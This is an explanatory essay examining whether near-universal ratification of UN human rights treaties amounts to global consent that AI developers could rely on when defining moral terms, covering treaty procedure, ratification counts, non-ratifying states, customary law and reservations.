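# Whether near-universal treaty ratification amounts to global consent on moral terms

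## What ratification is and how it is said to show global consent

Human rights treaties are agreements in which states promise one another to treat people in certain ways, such as not torturing them, giving them fair trials and schooling their children. The United Nations has produced nine main treaties of this kind since the 1960s, and most governments have joined most of them.

That record interests people who work on artificial intelligence. Companies offer the same AI systems in almost every country, and those systems have to work with moral terms, which are words such as "torture", "discrimination" and "violence" that carry a judgement and whose boundaries people dispute. Nobody has held a world vote on where the boundaries lie. Several writers therefore propose human rights as a common standard, arguing that the world already accepts them. A stronger version of the proposal is that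 humanity has already consented to the contents of the treaties because almost every state has ratified them, so a developer who builds the treaties' definitions into an AI system imposes nothing on anybody.

How far near-universal ratification shows global consent depends partly on what a government does when it ratifies a treaty. Ratifying is a more modest act than the word "consent" suggests.

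### How a treaty comes to bind a state

In an enforced disappearance, officials seize someone and then deny knowing where that person is. The convention against the practice is a good example of treaty-making because it passed through every stage fairly recently. UN Geneva (2026) traces it to a French initiative in 1979, which led the UN to set up a working group on disappearances the following year. In 1992 the General Assembly, in which every UN member has one vote, adopted a declaration on the subject. A declaration carries political weight but creates no treaty obligations. In 1998 the French jurist Louis Joinet drafted a convention that would have the force of law. Governments negotiated the draft, and in 2006 the Human Rights Council and then the General Assembly adopted the final text.

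Adopting a treaty settles its wording but does not bind any state, including those whose governments voted for it. A state that wants to go further usually signs, but signing still does not commit it to the treaty's terms. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which contains the rules for making treaties, a signatory only has to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify. The state becomes bound when it ratifies, which means declaring to the other parties that the treaty binds it. A state that never signed can become bound in a single step called accession. Either way, it becomes a state party. The Vienna Convention calls what the state gives at this point "consent to be bound", and the word "consent" in the phrase "global consent" comes from there.

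Ratification often has domestic and international parts. On 23 September 2025, Andorra signed the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (ICESCR), which covers matters such as work, health and schooling, according to the United Nations' *2025 Treaty Event* (2025). On 31 December, the head of government filed a proposal asking parliament, the Consell General, to approve ratification. Parliament's presiding officers took up the proposal on 7 January 2026, according to its official notice, *Edicte* (2026).

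A parliament's approval has no international effect by itself. The government still has to send a document, the instrument of ratification, to the treaty's depositary, which for all nine treaties is the UN Secretary-General. The United Nations reminded governments in April 2026 that the head of state, head of government or foreign minister must sign it. The document should also include any reservations, the statements by which a state excludes or alters particular provisions for itself. The treaty takes effect for the state soon afterwards. Estonia deposited its accession to the disappearance convention on 13 January 2026, and the convention took effect for Estonia on 12 February, according to the official notice in the United Nations' *International Convention for the Protection of All Persons from Enforced Disappearance* (2026).

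A new treaty also needs a minimum number of parties before it binds anyone. The disappearance convention reached its minimum in 2010. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), whose protections include fair trial, free speech and freedom from torture, needed thirty-five ratifications or accessions, followed by a three-month wait. The General Assembly adopted it in December 1966, and it came into force in March 1976, according to the NUS Centre for International Law's *1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights*.

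The same record shows that the states of Southeast Asia joined the covenant by quite different routes. Indonesia acceded in 2006 without ever having signed. Laos signed in 2000 and ratified almost nine years later, with a reservation. The government of Democratic Kampuchea, the Khmer Rouge regime, signed for Cambodia in October 1980. It had lost the capital to Vietnamese forces the year before but still held the country's seat at the UN. A later Cambodian government did not recognise that signature and acceded in 1992. A regime under which well over a million Cambodians had died could therefore sign a covenant on the right to life on the country's behalf. The law of treaties requires that an official be entitled to act for the state, but not that the population support the official or the treaty.

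### The declaration of 1948 and the treaties that followed

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (UDHR), the most famous human rights text, is not a treaty. The General Assembly adopted it on 10 December 1948 by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions: the Soviet Union, Byelorussia, Ukraine, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Yugoslavia, South Africa and Saudi Arabia. Two of the 58 members were absent. Most of Africa and parts of Asia were still under colonial rule and had no vote.

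No state has ratified the UDHR, because it is a General Assembly resolution, not a treaty. An argument from near-universal ratification therefore cannot rest on it, though people often cite it as what the world agreed to. In *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI*, Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) use the declaration as their main example of a cross-cultural set of rights. They point to its drafting committee, which included representatives of China, Chile, the Soviet Union, Lebanon and India, and to the larger group of countries that shaped the later covenants after decolonisation. They also count these texts as customary international law, which binds states through general practice accepted as law, even without a treaty. Many international lawyers would give that status only to particular rules, such as the ban on torture.

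The UN had planned a binding text from early on. During the drafting it split the project into a declaration of general principles and a covenant with legal commitments. The covenant was then split in two because governments disagreed about the relative importance of negative rights, which protect a person from interference, and positive rights, which entitle a person to something such as health care or schooling. The ICCPR covers most of the negative rights and the ICESCR most of the positive ones. The General Assembly adopted both in 1966. Governments had taken about two years to approve the declaration, which had no legal force, and took eighteen more to finish the binding covenants.

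### How many states have joined

The United Nations' *Highlighted Treaties*, a list for its 2026 treaty event, has nineteen entries under human rights, of which nine are free-standing conventions and ten are protocols and amendments to them. The table gives the number of parties for eight of the nine conventions. The top seven counts come from the United Nations' *Multilateral Treaties Deposited with the Secretary-General Close to Achieving Universal Participation* (2026) and are correct to 30 April 2026. UN Geneva (2025) reported the figure for the disappearance convention in March 2025, before Estonia joined.

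| Treaty | Adopted | In force | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on the Rights of the Child (CRC) | 1989 | 1990 | 196 |
| Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities | 2006 | 2008 | 193 |
| Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women (CEDAW) | 1979 | 1981 | 189 |
| International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination | 1965 | 1969 | 182 |
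| Convention against Torture (CAT) | 1984 | 1987 | 176 |
| International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) | 1966 | 1976 | 175 |
| International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (ICESCR) | 1966 | 1976 | 173 (174 by November 2026) |
| Convention against Enforced Disappearance | 2006 | 2010 | 77 (March 2025) |

Far fewer states have joined the ninth treaty, on migrant workers, than the seven most widely ratified. The committee that monitors it reported to the United Nations that 43 of the 46 members of the Council of Europe had not joined. Claims that "the human rights treaties" are universally ratified therefore refer to only seven of the nine.

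These numbers need careful reading, even for the seven. The UN has 193 members and the disability convention has 193 parties, but the two groups are not identical, because parties can include non-member states and international organisations (the European Union is one of the parties). "Near-universal" is also used loosely. It fits the convention on children, which every UN member except the United States has joined, better than the two covenants, which each have roughly twenty states outside them. The UN's own list of treaties "close to achieving universal participation" goes as low as the ban on anti-personnel mines, with 161 parties.

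The list also shows that the number of parties means little by itself. The 1988 convention against drug trafficking and the convention against corruption each have 192 parties, more than the treaties on women's rights, racial discrimination or torture. Hardly anyone concludes that the peoples of the world share a moral view of drugs, or that they feel more strongly about bribery than about torture. A high count shows that many governments found joining worthwhile, but inferring moral agreement from it requires further premises.

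### Why AI developers need an answer

Suppose one user in Manila and another in Oslo ask the same chatbot whether keeping a prisoner awake for four nights is torture. Any straight answer applies a definition of torture, which either someone at the company chose or the system learned from its training data without anyone choosing it. Prabhakaran and colleagues use the term "value imposition" for the danger that researchers who work mostly in Western institutions will build local values into systems used worldwide, while people elsewhere get little chance to object.

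Within one country, a legislature can settle what a word means for legal purposes, and citizens who dislike the result can vote for a different legislature. There is no global demos, or worldwide political community that can decide questions together, so nobody can approve a definition of torture on behalf of everyone a chatbot serves.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, frames this problem in terms of political philosophy. People hold reasonable but conflicting beliefs about value. Even someone who had found the true moral theory could not expect to persuade everyone else with evidence and reason, so designing AI around a single doctrine would impose it on those who reject it. Gabriel therefore proposes looking for a fair way to choose principles instead of looking for the true theory.

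One reply is to let each country's AI systems follow its own principles of justice. Gabriel thinks this works only up to a point. Some societies support practices that are oppressive or dangerous to life, and popularity does not excuse them. Decent societies also clash because they have different ideas of what is right. And AI may be hard to divide into national versions, much as the internet's basic design survived governments' efforts to localise it. These problems are reasons to look for principles with worldwide support, if any exist.

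### What the advocates of human rights claim

Gabriel proposes an overlapping consensus, the philosopher John Rawls's idea that people who disagree about religion and philosophy may still agree on principles for one limited subject, each for their own reasons. One person might support human rights because she believes life is sacred, another because he sees a kind of contract between states and citizens, and a third because such rights have a good record of preventing harm. Gabriel reports that many theorists believe such a global consensus exists around human rights, with justifications in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought.

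Gabriel concludes only that if a global overlapping consensus on human rights exists, developers can align AI with human rights and avoid imposing values. One difficulty is that negative rights have wide support but give little guidance about what to pursue, while positive rights give more guidance but have less support. Another is that the doctrine mainly governs relations between states and individuals, and it is unclear how to translate it for machines. Gabriel also worries that in the many published codes of AI ethics, shared words such as "fairness" may be placeholders that hide disagreement about what they require, and concludes that talk of an overlapping consensus on AI "may be premature". Gabriel mentions that international law has codified some human rights, but draws the evidence for consensus from traditions of thought, not from the number of ratifications.

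Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, make a narrower proposal with more confidence. They want every sufficiently capable AI system to treat a short list of negative rights as limits on its other actions. The list would probably include the right to life, security of the person, property and freedom from torture, which they describe as "already widely accepted and protected". Their evidence is that practically every legal system protects these to some extent, often through criminal law much older than the idea of human rights. They admit that states may not fully agree on negative rights as protection against the state. They expect states to agree more easily on protection against AI, since even an authoritarian government does not want dangerous machines violating rights in its streets.

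Bajgar and Horenovsky think the wording of existing treaties leaves the meaning of the rights unsettled. They quote the political theorist Richard Bellamy, who observes that charters use abstract language to win agreement and so postpone disputes about substance. They propose that an action respects human rights if a court-like body would judge that it does, and that AI systems learn to predict that body's judgements. They add that the list of rights would have to come from political deliberation and a document such as a new international convention. So their plan builds on treaties the world has already accepted, but the agreement that would actually govern AI has yet to be reached.

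Of these sources, only Chatham House, a policy institute in London, makes ratification itself part of the case. It says human rights law has more "international acceptance and legitimacy" than any other system of values, because every state is party to some of the core treaties and some treaties have near-universal ratification. It calls the framework "a universally agreed blueprint" for protecting human values and says the meaning of the obligations is reasonably well understood. It compares AI ethics today to human rights in the 1940s, when support was broad but nobody had settled what the term covered. Reaching agreed texts then took worldwide canvassing, negotiation and compromise.

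Chatham House also qualifies the claim. It grants that some countries increasingly contest the universality of human rights, and the consensus it still finds "to a large degree" is on the continued *relevance* of the old commitments, which is less than a consensus on their content. It makes a separate argument that doesn't depend on consent. Relations between the major powers are so poor that governments are unlikely to agree on a new framework, so AI policy should use the existing one. This is a respectable argument for the existing framework as a second-best option, but it is in tension with Bajgar and Horenovsky's plan, which depends on governments negotiating a new agreement.

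Prabhakaran and colleagues, among them Gabriel, ask which ideals command widespread or even global assent, and find human rights especially promising. They rely on how popular movements have used these rights. Indigenous movements and Arab Spring protesters claimed them, and anti-colonial movements invoked them against outside powers. From this they infer "widespread support" for a set of especially important claims, but they state that these rights do not cover all of AI ethics.

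None of these writers claims that the people of the world have consented, in the sense of being asked and saying yes. Gabriel makes a conditional claim about endorsement. Bajgar and Horenovsky claim acceptance, as do Prabhakaran and colleagues. Chatham House comes closest to claiming consent, because "universally agreed" suggests a completed act and the evidence it cites is a record of such acts.

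### The argument in five steps

The stronger claim appears when someone joins Gabriel's aim (no imposition of values) to Chatham House's evidence (nearly everyone has ratified). No one among these authors sets it out whole. Written out, it needs five steps:

1. Nearly every state has ratified the main human rights treaties.
2. A state that ratifies a treaty accepts the whole of its text.
3. A government's consent counts as the consent of its people.
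4. To accept a text is to agree on what its moral terms mean.
5. That agreement covers AI systems, including those that private companies build.

If all five steps hold, a developer can take the meaning of "torture" or "discrimination" from the treaties without needing a world electorate to approve it. Every step is necessary, so strong evidence for one does not make up for weak evidence for another. A count of 196 parties supports only the first step.

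Only the claim of *consent*, which implies that nobody is imposing anything, depends on every step. The weaker positions can do without some of them. A writer who claims only that people around the world believe in human rights can drop the first three steps and look at what people believe. Bajgar and Horenovsky need neither the fourth nor the fifth, because their court-like body would supply the meanings and their new convention would extend the rights to AI. Chatham House's second-best argument requires the treaties to be usable and available, but it doesn't require popular consent.

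### Consent, agreement and legitimacy

Much of the argument's appeal comes from running together three things that ordinary speech also runs together.

State consent is an act. An official signs an instrument, the Secretary-General receives it, and the state has obligations from a certain date. Those obligations apply whatever anyone believes, just as a tenant who signs a lease must follow its ban on pets even if she thinks the ban is absurd.

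Agreement, meaning the belief that a norm is correct, and consent can each exist without the other. Andorra did not sign the ICESCR until 2025, nearly six decades after the General Assembly adopted it, but the delay is no reason to think Andorrans doubted that children should go to school. According to UN Geneva's (2026) account of Andorra's March 2026 meeting with UN experts, the reason is that joining human rights treaties and carrying them out requires a great deal of legislative work from a parliament of 28 members.

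Legitimacy is a right to make rules for others. A legislature can have the right to set a speed limit that most drivers think too low, while a passer-by who puts up a speed limit sign has no such right, even if every driver favours that limit. An AI company could be in the passer-by's position even if its definition of torture matched what nearly everyone believes. Having this right is also different from being thought to have it. When Chatham House writes of the legitimacy of human rights law, it points to governments that know the treaties, constitutions that incorporate them and states that turn up for UN reviews. Those facts show that the law is recognised as legitimate, but not whether the recognition is deserved or whether any of it passes to a company that borrows the text.

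The phrase "the consent of the world's peoples" can likewise mean that people had a say in the decision (authorization) or that they hold the view in question (agreement). Step three is about authorization, and a referendum or a fairly elected parliament would be evidence of it. Surveys are better evidence of agreement, and they can be informative even about a country whose government has never ratified a treaty. Gabriel describes the ideal as people living under principles "that they have themselves endorsed", and a foreign minister's signature is at best indirect evidence of that endorsement.

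## States that have not ratified

The argument starts from the claim that nearly every state has ratified the main human rights treaties, which is true of the seven most widely joined ones. But its conclusion is about humanity, and counting states gives Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, the same weight as India, with 1.4 billion. The United States has not ratified one of the two covenants and China has not ratified the other, and almost all the leading AI companies are American or Chinese.

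### Counting states and counting people

The ICCPR has 175 parties. One of them, Palestine, is not a UN member, so 174 of the 193 UN members have joined and 19 have not. The ICESCR has 174 parties, including Andorra, which ratified in September 2026. Palestine is again one of them, so 20 UN members have not joined. The CRC's 196 parties are 192 UN members, the Holy See, Palestine, the Cook Islands and Niue, so one UN member has not joined. Dividing 196 by 193 gives a participation rate of 102% because the 196 includes the four non-members.

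The United Nations put the world's population in July 2023 at 8,092 million. The 19 member states outside the ICCPR had 1,575 million people, or 19.5% of the total. The 20 outside the ICESCR had 478 million, or 5.9%.

| | ICCPR | ICESCR |
|---|---|---|
| UN members outside the treaty | 19 of 193 (9.8%) | 20 of 193 (10.4%) |
| People living in those states | 1,575 million (19.5%) | 478 million (5.9%) |
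| Largest absentee | China, 1,423 million | United States, 343 million |
| Share of the world's people outside if that state joined | 1.9% | 1.7% |

About as many states have ratified one covenant as the other, but the states outside the ICCPR have more than three times as many people, almost entirely because of China. If China ratified the ICCPR, the share of people living outside it would fall from 19.5% to 1.9%, while the share of states outside it would fall only from 9.8% to 9.3%. Twelve of the nineteen states that have not ratified it have fewer than a million inhabitants each, and about 3.5 million in total.

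The figure for China rightly covers only the mainland, since the ICCPR applies in Hong Kong and Macao, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights*. Taiwan, which has 23 million people, is not counted because it is not a UN member. Its legislature approved both covenants in 2009, but the UN would not accept the ratification documents. Newer population projections change little. The French demographic institute's table, INED's *All countries*, puts the world population at 8,301 million in 2026, and Worldometer puts China's share at 17.0%, down from 17.6% in 2023.

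The case for global consent looks weaker if it relies on both covenants together. Twenty-four UN members are outside at least one of them, and 24% of the world's people live in those states.

None of these percentages measures how many people consented. Counting 1.4 billion Indians as inside the ICCPR assumes that India consented on their behalf when it acceded in 1979. That assumption is the argument's third step and needs its own defence. Even if it is granted, the headcount shows only how many people can be left out when "nearly every state" has ratified.

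### The United States and economic and social rights

Presidents Johnson, Nixon and Ford declined to sign the ICESCR, according to *Human Rights Treaty Poses Dangers for America*, a paper against the treaty from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Jimmy Carter signed it on 5 October 1977, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights*, and signed the ICCPR the same day. He sent both to the Senate in 1978.

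Under the US Constitution, a president may ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present agree, so 34 senators can block a treaty that the other 66 support. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee held hearings on the covenants in 1979. The Senate did not consent to the ICCPR until 1992, when it attached a set of reservations and understandings and George H. W. Bush ratified the treaty. The ICESCR is still with the committee 49 years after Carter signed it, and the full Senate has never voted on it.

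Successive administrations left the treaty unratified for different reasons. Carter's did not press the Senate for a vote. Reagan's and the elder Bush's held that economic and social rights were desirable goals, not really rights. Clinton's did not deny that they were rights but saw no benefit in fighting Congress, and Obama's said it was not seeking action "at this time".

The political case against the covenant has been fairly constant. In the 1990s, the Heritage Foundation objected that its rights to housing, food, a fair wage, paid vacations and health care were "expensive benefits" and an embrace of socialist principles. It also warned that a ratified treaty could have the same force as an act of Congress. *Whither the United States on Economic, Social, and Cultural Rights?*, published by the Washington policy institute CSIS, reports the same charge of "socialism" and links it to a longer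 official habit of putting civil and political rights first.

The objection also has a philosophical version that doesn't depend on anyone's view of socialism. The British philosopher Maurice Cranston argued in the 1960s that a human right has to be something everyone can actually have. A government can stop torturing people tomorrow, but a poor government cannot build hospitals it has no money for, and nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Cranston's favourite example was the right to paid holidays, which the ICESCR contains and which seems out of place beside freedom from slavery.

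Supporters of the covenant can reasonably reply that it requires each state to work towards the rights "progressively" and "to the maximum of its available resources", so a poor state that does what it can is complying. The American philosopher Henry Shue argued in 1980 that the contrast with civil rights is overdrawn. Protecting people from assault means paying for police, courts and prisons, and someone who is starving can't make much use of free speech. The worry about legal force is the easiest to address. The Senate declared in 1992 that US courts could not apply the ICCPR's main articles without further legislation, and it could make the same declaration about the ICESCR.

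The Center for Economic and Social Rights' *US Must Change Position on Economic and Social Rights* appeals to American history instead. Franklin Roosevelt proposed an "economic bill of rights" in 1944, Eleanor Roosevelt chaired the commission that drafted the UDHR, and the United States voted for a declaration that includes rights to work, social security and medical care. Since the US government has taken both sides, it is hard to describe its refusal to ratify as the settled moral view of the American people, though this history does not prove that such claims are rights.

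The two sides still disagree about whether a claim can be a *right* if fulfilling it depends on a budget. This is a disagreement about the meaning of a moral term, and it is narrower than either side's rhetoric suggests, since hardly anyone involved thinks it is fine for children to go hungry.

### Other treaties, and China's mirror image

The United States is the only UN member that has not ratified the CRC. It signed the treaty in 1995 under Bill Clinton, but no president has sent it to the Senate. Opponents mostly say that it would weaken parents' authority and give the federal government power over family law, which belongs to the states. Yet in 2002 the United States ratified two optional protocols to the CRC, on child soldiers and on the sale and sexual exploitation of children. Jimmy Carter signed CEDAW in 1980, and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved it in 1994 and 2002,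 but the full Senate has never voted on it.

China's record on the covenants is the reverse of the American one. It signed the ICESCR in 1997 and ratified it in 2001. It signed the ICCPR in October 1998 but, 28 years later, has not ratified it. Chinese officials have long said that the country must first bring its own laws into line. They may be sincere, but the ICCPR guarantees free expression and genuine periodic elections, and it would be difficult to reconcile one-party rule with those guarantees by revising a few statutes.

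Of the two largest states that have not ratified both covenants, the United States has ratified only the ICCPR and China only the ICESCR. A developer in California who takes moral terms from the ICESCR, or one in Hangzhou who takes them from the ICCPR, is using a treaty that the developer's own government has never agreed to be bound by.

### What the recent US withdrawals change

Since 2025 the United States has also been leaving bodies that promote or monitor human rights, which is easily confused with leaving the treaties.

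The Human Rights Council is a UN body of 47 states that the General Assembly elects for fixed terms. The first Trump administration left it in 2018 and the Biden administration returned, as The Independent's *US skips human rights review by UN body* recounts. Donald Trump ordered an end to US participation in February 2025. The US term had already run out in December 2024, so in practice the order meant that American diplomats stopped attending and would not seek another seat. Holding a seat has nothing to do with being bound by a treaty, and 146 UN members are without one at any given time.

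In January 2026 Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international bodies and agreements, 31 of them connected with the UN. The list included UN Women and the UN Population Fund, but none of the nine human rights treaties. Its inclusion of the UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved in 1992, the same year as the ICCPR, shows that a later government can withdraw a state's consent.

The missed review was part of the universal periodic review, in which governments examine each UN member's human rights record every four or five years. The United States took part during Trump's first term but did not attend its review on 7 November 2025. Human Rights Watch's *US Skips UN Periodic Rights Review* (2025) noted that no member had gone without a review since the UN created the procedure in 2006. Israel stayed away in 2013 but took part nine months later. The Council rescheduled the US review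 for 10 November 2026, and the US delegates stayed away again. The Council then agreed by consensus to postpone the review to January 2027, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UN body agrees to postpone review of U.S. rights record* (2026).

UA.News' *US misses UN human rights review, postponed to January* reports that diplomats apparently hope to avoid a confrontation and wait for the United States to change its mind. Human Rights Watch's *US Failure to Undergo UN Rights Review Should Not be Tolerated* (2026) argues that letting the absence go without consequences will teach other governments that attendance is optional, and asks for a UN briefing on the American record in March 2027.

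Legally, very little has changed. The United States remains a party to the ICCPR, the CAT and the convention on racial discrimination. The periodic review rests on a General Assembly resolution and its recommendations are not binding, so missing it breaches none of those treaties. The ICCPR has its own reporting duty, owed to the Human Rights Committee, an expert body separate from the Human Rights Council. A US delegation appeared before the Committee in October 2023. The United States could leave the CAT or the racial discrimination convention on a year's notice but has not given notice, and the ICCPR has no withdrawal clause.

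People who infer moral agreement from ratification treat a government's promise as a sign of what it accepts. That sign is weaker if the government will not discuss with other governments how it is keeping the promise, even though the promise is just as binding.

### When staying out is dissent

A state that has not ratified a treaty sometimes plainly disagrees with it. The Reagan and George H. W. Bush administrations rejected the norm by saying that economic and social rights were not really rights. In December 2021, the General Assembly passed a resolution on the right to food by 186 votes to 2, with the United States and Israel against. American diplomats explained that their government does not treat the right to food as an enforceable obligation.

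But a government can accept a norm and still object to outsiders checking its compliance. When the State Department explained the November 2026 absence, it accused the Council of a "persistent failure to condemn the most egregious human rights violators", according to the Los Angeles Times. In making that accusation, the department treated human rights violations as something to condemn. The same pattern is common among states that have ratified. An optional protocol to the ICESCR allows individuals to complain to the covenant's committee, but only 31 states had joined it by December 2025. More than 140 others have accepted the covenant without accepting that procedure.

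Some absences result from domestic procedure and show little about anyone's morals. The clearest case is the disability convention. In December 2012, the US Senate voted 61 to 38 in favor, five votes short of the required two-thirds. In a country where a simple majority could approve a treaty, the same vote would have led to ratification, and people would now cite it as proof of American agreement. For small states, the obstacle is often a lack of staff. A government with only a few lawyers has to review its laws before joining and write reports for years afterwards. This probably explains why some of the twelve very small states outside the ICCPR have not joined, better than any objection to fair trials does.

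China's absence is harder to classify because its behavior so far is roughly what we would expect from a government that intended to ratify slowly or from one that never intended to ratify.

Not every state that has failed to ratify a treaty opposes its aims. This helps the argument from ratification less than it might seem to, because the argument requires consent, and failing to object is not consent. Just as American senators can block a disability treaty whose aims most of them support, a government elsewhere can also ratify a treaty whose aims it dislikes, and counting the parties does not distinguish such governments from those that agree.

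### Why a large majority is not everyone

If only a few states have not ratified and their reasons are poor, someone might argue that ratification by 174 of 193 states is close enough to global consent, since no decision on this scale will ever be unanimous and democracies settle grave questions with 51% of the vote.

Democracies can bind a dissenting minority because their citizens are already subject to a rule for making decisions before they vote, though whether citizens ever agreed to that rule is an old problem in political philosophy. Treaty-making has no such rule. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a state outside it without that state's consent, even if almost every other state has joined. The ICESCR's 174 ratifications by other states therefore do not bind the United States, which has not ratified it.

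Governments sometimes agree to be bound by a majority. Two-thirds of UN members, including the five permanent members of the Security Council, can amend the UN Charter for all members. Under the ICCPR, however, an amendment accepted by two-thirds of the parties binds only those that accepted it. So even among the ICCPR's parties, a large majority cannot consent on behalf of the rest.

Those who argue from ratification can therefore claim the consent of the states that joined and admit that the others have given none. Or they can claim that some threshold, perhaps 90% of states, counts as the consent of all, but then they have to justify the threshold. The parties to the ICCPR make up more than 90% of states but just under 81% of the world's people, so the result can depend on which is counted. Nobody has ever put such a rule to the world for approval, so adopting one would be the kind of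 imposition that the appeal to consent was meant to avoid. The philosopher Thomas Christiano would discount unreasonable refusals, but a state that refuses without good grounds has still not consented.

A norm that 174 governments have formally accepted is less parochial than one a company wrote for itself, and a developer can reasonably prefer it for that reason. This is a more modest claim than global consent, because it relies on broad support and does not assume that the states that have not ratified agree.

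### Can customary law fill the gap?

International lawyers reply that customary international law binds states even without a treaty. The United States, for example, has never ratified the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, but it regards much of that treaty as customary law and applies it. If the rules in human rights treaties have become custom in the same way, they also bind states that have not ratified those treaties.

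The argument that customary law binds states that have not ratified works for a small number of rules. In 1987 the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers and judges, listed the human rights violations that it thought customary law forbids: genocide, slavery, murder and enforced disappearance by the state, torture and other cruel treatment, prolonged arbitrary detention, systematic racial discrimination, and any consistent pattern of gross violations. The list does not mention schooling, health care, free speech or equality between women and men. In 1994 the Human Rights Committee gave a longer list that included freedom of religion, the presumption of innocence and a ban on advocating racial hatred. The United States had excluded that ban by reservation two years earlier, which weakens the claim that the rule is generally accepted.

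The longer a list of customary rights gets, the weaker the evidence for it tends to be. Lawyers usually identify custom by looking at what states do. A great many states torture, so lawyers who count the ban on torture as custom rely heavily on what governments say, including denials by those that torture. Bruno Simma and Philip Alston, two international lawyers, complained in the late 1980s that this method lets writers pick the rights they already favour, and that the American list looked suspiciously like American law. The list's omission of a right to food supports their complaint.

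A state that openly objects while a customary rule is forming, and keeps objecting, is not bound by it. The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body on international law, restated this persistent objector rule in 2018. If a right to food were becoming customary law, the American votes and explanations would be the kind of record a persistent objector needs. The United States, the largest absentee, therefore has a good claim to be exempt on economic and social rights, where custom is most needed to fill the gap left by non-ratification. China would have a harder time claiming an exemption on civil and political rights, because it has signed the ICCPR and promised for decades to prepare for ratification.

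The exemption does not apply to peremptory norms, the few rules from which no state may depart. The Commission's 2022 list of examples includes the bans on genocide, slavery, torture and racial discrimination. Gaps in ratification therefore hardly affect whether the ban on torture binds a state. But because the ban binds states whether or not they agree to it, a writer who uses it to cover states that have not ratified is no longer arguing from consent. Ordinary customary law has a milder form of the same problem, since it treats silence as acceptance and binds new states to rules that formed before they existed.

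In one American case, the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights applied a rule to a state that had refused to accept it. A Nevada court had sentenced Michael Domingues to death for murders he committed at sixteen. The United States had entered a reservation to the ICCPR to keep the option of executing people for crimes they committed as minors. In 2002 the Commission found that the ban on such executions had become peremptory and bound the United States despite the reservation. It could reach that result only because, in its view, the rule no longer depended on US consent.

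## Reservations and what they leave out

Reservations exist so that states can ratify a treaty without accepting all of its text. The United States, for example, counts as one of the ICCPR's 175 parties despite its reservation on executing people for crimes they committed as minors. This conflicts with the second step of the argument from ratification, that a state which ratifies a treaty accepts all of it.

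### How reservations became easy

Until the middle of the twentieth century, a state could usually join a multilateral treaty with a reservation only if every other party agreed, which kept the text the same for everyone. This rule broke down over the Genocide Convention of 1948, which has no clause on reservations. The Soviet Union and several other states made reservations refusing to let the International Court of Justice hear disputes under the convention without their agreement. Other governments objected, and the UN Secretary-General did not know whether to count the reserving states as parties, so the General Assembly asked the Court for its opinion.

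In 1951 the Court answered, by seven votes to five, that a state could be a party even if some other parties objected to its reservation, as long as the reservation was compatible with the convention's "object and purpose". *Women's rights* (De Pauw, 2013), a study of reservations to CEDAW, traces this answer to the Court's view that states joining a convention against genocide share a single interest in preventing it, rather than trading advantages with one another. The Court wanted as many states as possible to join.

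Looser rules on reservations partly explain both why human rights treaties have so many parties and why many of those parties did not accept the full text. Under the old rule, there would probably be fewer parties, each accepting the full text. This complicates the argument from ratification, because allowing reservations increases the number of states that ratify but weakens the claim that they consented to the same terms.

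In 1969 the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties turned the Court's test into a general rule. A state may attach a reservation unless the treaty forbids it, the treaty allows only certain others, or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Nobody checks in advance whether a reservation meets these conditions. The other parties have twelve months to object, and silence counts as acceptance. A state that objects can refuse to have the treaty in force between itself and the reserving state, but governments rarely do.

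An ordinary objection to a reservation changes little in a human rights treaty. In a trade agreement, if a state enters a reservation on cheese and a cheese-exporting country objects, the cheese clause does not apply between them. The exporter can then keep its own tariff on cheese, which gives the first state a reason to reconsider. But if a state enters a reservation on a mother's equal right to pass her nationality to her children, and Sweden objects, the clause does not apply between the two states to the extent of the reservation, which is what the reserving state wanted. Sweden is very unlikely to retaliate by taking the right away from Swedish mothers, so the reserving state has little reason to reconsider.

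### What follows from an invalid reservation

The Vienna Convention does not specify what happens to a state whose reservation fails the test. The European Court of Human Rights gave one answer in 1988. A police board in Lausanne had fined a woman named Marlène Belilos for joining an unauthorised demonstration, and Switzerland relied on a declaration that limited her right to have a court fully review the fine. The court found the declaration invalid and held Switzerland to the whole article as if the declaration had never existed, which lawyers call severing the reservation.

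The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the ICCPR, took the same view in General Comment 24, an interpretation of the treaty it published in November 1994. The Committee reasoned that states often fail to object to bad reservations and that it could not assess a state's compliance without knowing the state's obligations. It therefore claimed the task of judging reservations. It added that an unacceptable reservation would "generally be severable", leaving the state bound by the covenant without the reservation.

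The United States, the United Kingdom and France protested. De Pauw reports that the United States called severance completely at odds with established legal practice. It had ratified the ICCPR two years earlier with reservations that it regarded as an integral part of its consent, and it warned that striking down any of them could nullify the whole ratification. The United Kingdom accepted that the Committee had to take some view of reservations to do its work, but argued that a state whose reservation is fundamentally incompatible with a treaty has not become a party unless it withdraws the reservation. France likewise argued that reservations are conditions on a state's consent, so an unacceptable condition makes the consent invalid.

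The dispute matters here because severance gives a state obligations that it expressly declined. If the tenant in the earlier example crosses out the ban on pets before signing her lease, a judge might rule that she was not entitled to do so and hold her to the ban anyway, or might declare the lease void. Either ruling could be legally sound, but her signature would not prove that she agreed to the ban.

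A state that attaches a reservation to a treaty has not consented to everything in it. If the reservation is valid, the state has consented to less than the full text. If the reservation is invalid and a court severs it, the state is bound by the full text but did not consent to all of it. If the reservation is invalid and cannot be severed, the state is not a party, and the count of parties in the argument's first step is too high.

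Supporters of severance reasonably reply that a state's wish to join a treaty usually outweighs its wish to keep a particular reservation. Switzerland, for example, threatened to leave the European Convention on Human Rights over the Belilos judgment but stayed. Some treaties, including CEDAW, also expressly forbid incompatible reservations, so a state that joins has accepted that rule and the risk of losing its exception.

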